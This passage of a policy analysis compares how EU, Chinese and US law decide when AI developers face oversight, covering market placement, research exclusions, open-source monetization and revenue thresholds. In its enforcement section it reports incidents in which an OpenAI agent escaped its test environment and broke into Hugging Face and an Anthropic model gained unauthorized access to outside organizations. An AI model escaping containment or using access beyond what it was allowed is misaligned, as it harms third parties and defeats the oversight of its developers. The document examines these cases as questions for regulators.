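The directive also includes a "development risk" defense, under which a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries keeping the defense, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defense is most useful to a developer whose model fails in a way no one has seen before, and testing in advance might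 reveal that kind of failure.

Defenders of liability reply that it works before anyone goes to court. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and it may know much better than a regulator which precautions are worth their cost. Insurers can add pressure by charging careless developers more. Months before the directive applied, Reed Smith was urging companies to assign responsibility for safety updates, document how they handle vulnerabilities, and review their insurance. It also advised them to protect privileged legal analysis from disclosure, so some of the effort goes into winning lawsuits rather than making products safer.

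The chatbot cases offer mixed evidence for this reply. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine suit, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Lawsuits probably contributed to both decisions, although politicians and regulators were also pressing the companies, and both changes came after deaths. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and if it did so prematurely, as alleged, the prospect of being sued did not stop it. The expected cost of lawsuits was probably low then, because Garcia had not yet sued and no court had held a chatbot app to be a product, so clearer law should deter companies more.

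Liability also works better when other duties start early. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, including a rule that requires the product to log its operation. Someone injured during a free release may need those logs as much as a later subscriber would, but the product would not have to keep them if the logging duty began only with the first payment.

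## Supply on the market under the EU AI Act

Most duties for developers under the EU's 2024 AI Act begin when a developer first supplies an AI system or model in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges for it. Making money matters mainly because open-source models are partly exempt from these duties, and a developer loses that exemption by profiting from the model in certain ways.

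### Supplying, placing and putting into service

The Act's trigger for oversight depends on three definitions in Article 3. "Making available on the market" means supplying a system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays for it. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" applies only to systems, and covers both supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use and a developer's own use of the system in the EU for its intended purpose.

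The company in the first example opened its model to the public as a free preview in April and began charging in September. If people in the EU could use the preview, the company placed the model on the market in April, because that was when it first supplied the model to others in the EU in the course of business. The definitions don't depend on whether a release is called a preview, and the first subscription in September doesn't change the date. To delay placing the model on the market, the company would have had to keep the preview out of the EU.

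The Act doesn't define "commercial activity". The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, treats supply as commercial if it happens in a business context. How regular the supply is and what the supplier intends also matter. Non-profit organizations can qualify, but hobbyists and charities that only occasionally supply something usually don't. A start-up with no revenue is therefore covered, while a student who posts a homemade model probably isn't. A university that runs a popular public chatbot for years is a harder case.

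Commercial activity isn't part of the definition of putting into service. If a public hospital builds software to rank emergency patients and uses it on its own wards, it has put a system into service without selling anything.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of how a model can reach the market. A developer can supply it through a software library, a programming interface, a public download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own servers, a website chatbot, or a mobile app. The ninth example is internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, although lawyers dispute how far the Act covers internal use.

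None of these routes requires the provider to charge for the model or release it to the general public. Supplying it to one business in the EU is enough, so a restricted preview like that of Claude Mythos would count as soon as one European organization had access.

A developer also cannot easily avoid the Act by selling through an intermediary. Suppose it supplies a model only to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The Commission then treats the developer as the model's provider, the party that must meet the Act's requirements for it. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, however, the software company becomes the provider and must meet those requirements, even though it may know little about how the model was trained.

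The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

### Research and testing before release

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes research in two places. Article 2(6) excludes a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which its maker "specifically developed" it and put it into service. This applies equally to a drug company's laboratory and a university's, but the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exclusion narrow. A neuroscience group that builds a model to classify brain scans for a study is outside the Act, but a hospital that later uses the model to diagnose patients can't rely on the exclusion. Researchers who run their study on an ordinary commercial chatbot probably can't either, since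 its maker didn't build it for science. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the Act's duties could apply to AI researchers in many more cases than people assume.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, including development with a commercial aim. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, counts experiments, planning, pre-training and post-training among these activities.

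The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer testing a high-risk system this way, such as software that screens job applicants, needs a test plan, the approval of a national authority and, generally, the informed consent of the people involved. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the trial counts as approved. It can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. A company that opens an unfinished chatbot to everyone can't easily claim to be running such a trial, because it is also supplying the chatbot.

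The legal scholar Michèle Finck objects that the exclusion in Article 2(8) may add little. The Act's duties for providers already apply largely to those who place a system or model on the market or put a system into service, so a developer with an unreleased product would usually have no duties even without the exclusion. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) could still matter in marginal cases, for example under the rule that covers foreign providers when someone uses their system's output in the EU.

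Under the Commission's reading, the exclusion has even less effect for the most advanced models. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main pre-training run, and it expects providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, so the duty to notify can arise before training starts.

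These early duties are hard to reconcile with an exclusion for all development before market entry. One possible reading is that a developer owes them once it intends to supply the model. The guidelines suggest this reading when they discuss companies that were training models in August 2025 "with a view to" placing them on the market. But outsiders can't observe an intention, and a developer can say it hasn't decided. A trigger based on supply is much less clear when regulators have to apply it before any supply takes place.

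### When an open-source model counts as monetized

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

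Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties and the last. They still need the copyright policy and the summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whether or not anyone makes money from them.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, subject only to conditions such as attribution and proportionate safety restrictions. The Commission rejects licenses that require further permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.3 license has such a condition, so the model doesn't qualify, whether or not it is monetized.

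The provider also must not monetize the model, and the European Commission interprets this broadly. A provider monetizes a model if it lets academics use it for free but charges businesses, or if users have to buy support, training or maintenance to get access. Offering the model only on the provider's own website also counts if the site charges for entry or shows paid advertisements. The provider may still sell optional extras, such as support and premium versions with more features, as long as the free model remains fully usable without them.

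Personal data can count as payment too. Recital 103 of the Act repeats the product liability directive's exception for data used only for security, compatibility or interoperability, while the Commission's guidelines mention only security. A provider that required users to register so that it could check the model's compatibility with their software would qualify for the recital's exception but perhaps not the guidelines'. Neither text is binding on its own, so a court would have to settle the point. Both texts also make an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which under the usual EU definition have fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets.

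The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that their openness already provides much of the transparency the documentation is meant to secure. The second reason fits poorly with the monetization test, since an advertisement next to the download button doesn't make the published weights less informative. The test makes more sense as a way to reserve the exemption for developers who give their models away, and it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

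### One model, four releases

Suppose a company in Toronto trains a language model with 3 × 10^24 operations. That exceeds 10^23, the Commission's rough indicator of a general-purpose model, but is too low to trigger the Act's presumption of systemic risk. The company has no other models in the EU and is choosing how to release this one.

If the company offers a free chatbot and keeps the weights secret, it takes on all five duties, though the second requires little while no other company can build on the model. The chatbot is also an AI system, so the company must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI and add machine-readable marks to the chatbot's output. These transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks.

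If the company instead posts the weights in a public repository under a qualifying license, its only remaining duties are the copyright policy and the training summary. Any business that turns the model into a chatbot takes on the transparency duties for that chatbot. Releasing the weights this way gets the lightest treatment, even though the company can't recall copied weights the way it can switch off a chatbot.

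Next, suppose the company offers the same weights under the same license, but only on its own website, which carries advertising. Users still pay nothing, but the company has monetized the model and must fulfill all five duties. If the company also posted the weights in a public repository without advertising, the exemption would probably apply again, because the Commission's example is about exclusive hosting. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply if a user posted that copy instead, as the license allows.

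The company has five duties if it keeps the weights secret and charges for an API, the same number as for the free chatbot. It would keep the exemption if it kept the weights freely available and charged only for the convenience of the API.

| Release | Documentation for authorities and other developers | Copyright policy and training summary | EU representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot, secret weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
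| Open weights in a public repository | No | Yes | No |
| Open weights only on an advertising-funded site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid interface, secret weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any of these, if the model has systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the company would also have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the most directly concerned with severe harm, and they are the same whether or not the company charges for the model.

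A customer who modifies a model can also become a provider. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute, which here means more than 10^24 operations. Most fine-tuning uses far less than that. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that has never sold anything can therefore still be fined up to €15 million.

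The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to September 1.

Two incidents during the summer presented a harder case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)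 raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers disagree.

The outcome may depend on which model did what. If a model was already on the market, its provider had continuing duties, and Article 2(8) offers no protection. The European Commission also counts cyberattacks related to a model among the serious incidents that providers of models with systemic risk must report. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI could argue that it was still testing that model before market entry. The Commission could reply that the test reached the real world. The Act's definition of real-world testing weakens that reply, because it describes a planned trial of a system for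 its intended purpose, and nobody planned the break-in.

Some of the Commission's strongest powers would also be of little use against an unreleased model. A spokesman said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but a company can't withdraw a model it never put on the market.

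By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Market entry is easier to observe than compute or test results, at least when a release is public.

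The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July 27, did not change this trigger or either research exclusion. It simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, to those built into regulated products. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives developers a reason to release systems before those dates.

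The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Toronto company would therefore answer to one authority for both its model and its free chatbot.

### Service to the public in China

China chose a different trigger in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A draft from April 2023 did not explicitly exclude them.

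Price is irrelevant under the Chinese measures, as it is in the EU, but the Chinese test requires a service to the public, whereas the EU test requires commercial activity. A company that sells a model to one bank for internal use has placed it on the EU market, even though it probably isn't serving the public under the Chinese measures. The Chinese test covers a university's free public chatbot, while coverage under the EU test depends on whether the university is acting commercially. It isn't always clear what counts as serving the public, because the Chinese measures also cover services supplied through programming interfaces, and a business that buys such access may pass the service on to consumers.

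In China, a provider that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, public chatbots need official clearance before launch. The AI Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to get permission before release, even for models with systemic risk. China's focus on services offered to the public suits the measures' concern with what people read and see, but it doesn't cover a developer whose dangerous model never reaches the public.

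## Company revenue as a threshold in United States law

New York and Illinois have followed California in placing heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's trigger, this threshold doesn't depend on supplying any particular model. A company counts all its revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, and adds the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

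### Duties above and below $500 million

Revenue matters only for a company that is already a frontier developer. Under California's definitions, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A start-up that gives someone else's frontier model a little extra training therefore seems to fall outside the law, whatever it earns.

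California requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report that gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only a large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A smaller developer therefore doesn't have to disclose whether anyone tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons.

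Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, though the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a small company may not have to report a theft when it happens.

Large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, and protects unreleased weights.

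The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will divide developers at the same revenue figure from January 2027. It gives developers in both tiers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the program's running costs. The statement covers ownership and contacts rather than safety, so this is a registration requirement, not a form of prior approval.

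The New York threshold also affects who can be fined. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face those fines.

Illinois adopted the same threshold in SB 315, which its governor signed in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an auditor by January 1, 2028, or within 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend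 on the audit's result.

| Law or bill | Financial test for the tier | Duties of the tier |
|---|---|---|
| All three states, every frontier developer | None | Basic transparency report, incident reports |
| California, large | Over $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year | Framework, published risk summaries, reports to the state on internal use |
| New York, large | The same | California's duties, plus registration and fees |
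| Illinois, large | The same | New York's duties, plus an annual outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer | None | Transparency report, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Framework, annual outside audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending in 36 months | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

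The last three rows describe a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

### How the states arrived at the figure

California's bill had no revenue test at first. In early July 2025, it applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The same amendments would have required annual outside audits from 2030.

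By September the bill had a $500 million threshold and no longer required audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both changes among those made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Its analysis doesn't explain why $500 million was a better figure than $100 million or connect either figure to a level of danger, so the threshold looks like the product of negotiation.

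Raising the threshold did not simply weaken the bill, because the September version required smaller companies to produce the basic transparency report and to report incidents. In July all the main duties fell on "large developers", so a revenue test in that definition would have exempted smaller companies from all of them.

New York started with a test based on cost. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The bill priced that computing power at average published cloud rates at the start of training and counted only each model's final training run. A company that owned its chips therefore could not avoid coverage by citing low running costs, and the test applied whether or not a company had customers.

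That version also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer had trained it on a frontier model's output to have similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation, and its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The legislature later replaced this text with definitions close to California's, which don't mention distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the change narrows the class of large developers and may make it easier to comply in several states. Companies gained a common definition, but New York gave up a test based on the models a developer had built for one based on its revenue.

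### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that used the states' $500 million revenue threshold. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years.

In July they introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The new bill dropped the $500 million figure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer is large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates both had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Spending on training, modification, security or evaluation counts. Developers repeat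 the calculation on the first day of every month.

This revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, far lower than the states'. A company with sales of $100 million a year and a billion-dollar research program would be large under the federal test but not in California. The spending condition, however, excludes some companies that California covers. A bank with billions in revenue that trains a single frontier model for $200 million and spends little else on AI would be a large frontier developer in California but not under the FRONTIER Act.

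The bill's heaviest regular duty falls on the very large developers. Each must hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier has access to unredacted records and must report at least every six months. It judges whether the developer's framework is good enough, whereas the audit in the tier below mainly checks that the developer follows its own framework. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk to meet the bill's standard. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

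The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This emergency power applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue or spending. Unlike New York's, the civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules also apply to frontier developers of any size, and can reach $1 million per violation per day.

Under the bill, officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. If a cheap model from a small company turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to change the definition to cover it. Similarly, California's bill of July 2025 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but not extend it to less well-resourced companies without new legislation.

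The definition of an affiliate may also need correcting. State laws treat companies as affiliates if they are linked by control "directly or indirectly", but the federal text mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the federal definition excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, which is unlikely to be what the drafters intended.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the bill targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The states' $500 million threshold could therefore disappear soon after the last of these laws takes effect, but the bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it and that the House referred it to two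 committees on July 23, with no later action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, has no financial threshold. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Its commitments are voluntary and apply only to the companies that signed, regardless of how much a company earns or spends.

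### From the first sale to the heavier duties

Suppose a developer has already trained a frontier model when it starts selling access in March 2027, and it earns $2 billion by the end of December. Because its revenue in the previous calendar year was zero, it stays in the lower tier in all three states throughout 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028. In Illinois, it must then hire an auditor by the end of March 2028, more than a year after its first sale.

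A developer that earns $450 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 stays in the lower tier until January 2029. By then it may have released several generations of models without having to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk.

The federal test would cover the developer sooner. This example assumes that the $2 billion arrives at a steady $200 million a month, that the developer has already spent more than $1 billion on AI, and that a law with the FRONTIER Act's test has been in force for over a year. The developer passes $50 million in March and is classified as large on April 1, 2027. Its framework is due 90 days later, at the end of June. If sales continue at the same rate and its spending passes $10 billion, it is classified as very large on May 1, 2029.

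Neither design ties the heavier duties to the first sale. The federal version comes close for developers with expensive research programs, because they have already met the spending condition and need only modest sales to meet the other.

### Laboratories without revenue

Suppose an independent laboratory spends $5 billion on a frontier model and sells nothing. With no revenue, it doesn't count as large in any of the three states. It doesn't count as large under the FRONTIER Act either, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. It must still report critical safety incidents, but it has to publish a transparency report only if it makes the model available to outsiders, and it has no duty to write a framework or to report on the risks of using the model internally.

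New York's original test would have covered a laboratory with no revenue if its final training runs had cost more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it if it spent $1 billion a year on research. They worry about theft and sabotage, which can happen before a company has any customers, and research spending is a reasonable sign that a company has something worth stealing.

Anthropic suggested a similar solution in July 2025, when it proposed a federal transparency law. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research or capital. A company could qualify by meeting either threshold, while the FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending.

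Safe Superintelligence is the clearest real example of a laboratory that might fit this description. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and said it would release no other product first. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. If it still sells nothing, its own revenue doesn't make it a large frontier developer, even if it has spent all of that money. It may not be a frontier developer at all. That depends on how much compute it has used for training, which none of these laws requires a company to publish if it releases nothing.

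The affiliate rule narrows this gap by including affiliates' revenue in a laboratory's total. A research laboratory inside Google, or a new one controlled by a rich industrial group, is therefore classed as large from the day it starts training a frontier model. Only independent laboratories funded by investors can spend billions and stay in the lower tier, and most of them eventually start selling.

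The definitions in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act don't specify whether "gross revenues" include interest. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $120 million a year, which is more than double the federal threshold for three years. If interest counts, a laboratory could become large under the FRONTIER Act without any customers. Accountants usually separate a technology company's investment income from its revenue, so interest probably doesn't count, but a regulation could settle the question.

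### Sparing start-ups

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, objects to revenue thresholds. He argues that a model is not safer just because a small company made it, and that a company's total revenue may have nothing to do with AI.

His first point is hard to rebut when a law is meant to prevent catastrophe. All three state laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon does the same harm whether its developer earns $5 million or $5 billion. Legislators have partly conceded this. California's law includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and a separate Illinois bill repeats it.

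Chilson's second point describes the law correctly. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, so money from satellite launches helps determine how California treats the developer of Grok. But the rule prevents a company from escaping the upper tier by putting its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. The FRONTIER Act's spending condition meets Chilson's objection better, because at least one of its two figures has to come from AI.

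The sponsors of these laws mainly cite the cost of compliance. A young company has fewer lawyers and safety staff than Google, so it would find the same rules harder to follow. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defends the FRONTIER Act by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Obernolte says the bill would protect the public without undermining American innovation by focusing on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

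The compute threshold already excludes almost every start-up, which weakens that argument. Training a frontier model in a year would take about 10,000 A100 chips running at full speed. Renting them would cost nearly $90 million, assuming $1 an hour for each chip. Newer chips would lower that cost, but no chip runs at full speed in practice, which would raise it. A company that can pay for such a run can also pay a few people to document how it tests the model and publish the results.

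The $500 million threshold is hardest to justify when it excuses smaller frontier developers from publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk. The exemption saves them little money, and the public learns nothing about models that may be as capable as those of larger rivals. A financial threshold is easier to justify for outside audits, which cost more. Revenue also makes sense as a basis for fees, because it shows who can pay.

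Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a developer is building, but it is still an imperfect measure of danger. A company can spend $1 billion on systems that recommend videos. The FRONTIER Act's definition also includes money spent on security and evaluation, so if two developers have the same training budget, the one that spends more on these precautions reaches the threshold slightly sooner. A legislator could fix that by excluding safety spending, but this would lead to disputes about which spending is for safety.

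### Would developers stay below the threshold?

A threshold can also change how companies behave. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. For example, firms of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied all French firms between 1995 and 2007.

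Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but France had too many firms just below 50 employees and too few above. The economists built a model in which more capable managers run larger firms, and each manager decides whether growing past 50 employees is worth the added cost. They estimated that this cost had to be equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor to produce the pattern in the data. The total loss was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the difference arises because rigid wages leave some people without work when firms hold back from hiring. Workers lost the most from the rules, while small firms gained.

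These estimates show that firms respond to size thresholds, but the numbers don't transfer to frontier AI. France had thousands of firms near 50 employees. Few companies have trained a frontier model, and the best known, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have revenue far above $500 million. There may be no frontier developer close enough to the threshold to keep its revenue below it.

An AI developer also has less reason to stay below a revenue threshold than a French firm had to stay below 50 employees. The French rules raised the cost of labor for as long as a firm stayed above the line, so a firm of 49 people with modest prospects might not have found one more employee worth hiring. An AI developer with $490 million of revenue is probably growing fast, and its investors paid for that growth. If an audit and the other duties cost $5 million a year, the company would be foolish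 to turn away $100 million of new business to avoid them, unless that business was barely profitable.

A developer with $495 million in revenue by December could still delay a $10 million contract until January and stay in the lower tier for another year. The affiliate rule prevents it from splitting into two companies under the same owner, but not from postponing a sale. The FRONTIER Act's monthly test removes most of this advantage, because the delayed contract counts at the start of the following month.

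The federal bill is more open to a different kind of avoidance. An investor-funded laboratory that spends billions can stay out of the upper tiers by keeping its revenue to $50 million over three years. The sales it gives up may be small compared with its spending, especially if it cares more about research than about customers. It could still offer its model to the public for free.

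## How nuclear, driverless taxi, medical device and aviation rules treat commercial use

Reactors, driverless cars, medical devices and aircraft can all hurt people, including some who never paid for them. US regulators treat commercial use of each differently from research or private use, so their rules contain several working definitions of "commercial." Oversight does not begin with the first sale in any of the four fields.

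| Field | Needed without any sale | Added by commercial use | Test for commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactors | A federal license | Advisory committee review, a mandatory hearing, a fixed license term | Share of annual costs devoted to certain sales |
| Driverless taxis in California | A testing permit, and a carrier permit to take passengers | A deployment permit, and approval of a passenger safety plan if the car has no driver | Collecting fares |
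| Medical devices | Ethics review and patient consent for a study, plus federal approval if the risk is significant | Federal clearance or approval for most riskier devices | Offering the device for sale or, during a study, charging more than cost |
| Small aircraft | A licensed pilot and a certified aircraft | A commercial pilot's license, and often an air carrier certificate | Receiving anything of value |

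### Research reactors that sell isotopes or power

Universities and companies use small reactors to train students, test materials and make radioactive isotopes for hospital scans and treatments. Every such reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whether or not its operators sell anything, and sales affect only the class of license. Class 104 licenses, described in eCFR's *Class 104 licenses; for medical therapy and research and development facilities*, cover noncommercial reactors that are useful for research. Commercial reactors need a class 103 license. The Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to regulate research reactors as lightly as safety and security allow.

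On April 24, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed how it decides whether a reactor is commercial. Under the old test, described in its *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026), a reactor was commercial if more than 50% of the annual cost of owning and operating it went to making materials, products or energy for sale, or to selling services other than research and education. Under the new rule, a reactor that is useful for research is commercial if more than 75% of its annual costs go to selling energy and "nonenergy services", or more than 50% to selling energy alone.

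Suppose a reactor costs $10 million a year. If $6 million of that goes to making isotopes for sale and the rest to research, the reactor would have been commercial under the old rule but now stays in the research class. If $5.5 million goes to selling electricity, the reactor is commercial under both rules.

The new wording covers services and energy but omits the materials and products named in the old test, so it may not cover isotopes, which look more like products than services. If making isotopes counts as a service, a reactor that spends $8 million of its $10 million on them is commercial. Otherwise, it stays in the research class however many isotopes it sells.

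Payment alone doesn't make a reactor commercial, because sales of research, education and training don't count towards either limit. A reactor could spend its entire budget testing materials for paying companies and still be a research reactor.

Congress also changed how the law measures commercial use. A 2019 law used the share of a reactor's costs recovered through sales, and a 2024 law replaced this with the share of costs devoted to sales. The difference matters when a product is profitable. For example, a reactor with $10 million in total costs might spend $4 million of that making isotopes and sell them for $8 million. If isotopes count as services, this reactor was commercial under the 2019 wording because it recovers 80% of its costs, but it is a research reactor under the 2024 wording because it devotes only 40% of its costs to sales.

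A commercial license adds three main requirements: review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a mandatory hearing, and a fixed term of no more than 40 years. These requirements may change because the commission is reviewing its rules under a May 2025 executive order.

These percentages don't measure danger, because two identical reactors contain the same radioactive material even if one makes isotopes for sale and the other is used only to teach students. The commission can tolerate such a crude test because it has to license both. It expected the 2026 change to save the government and the 32 existing research licensees about $44,000 in total, mostly by avoiding exemption paperwork. It did not expect any new applicants as a result.

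### Driverless taxis in California

Two state agencies regulate driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car is safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers.

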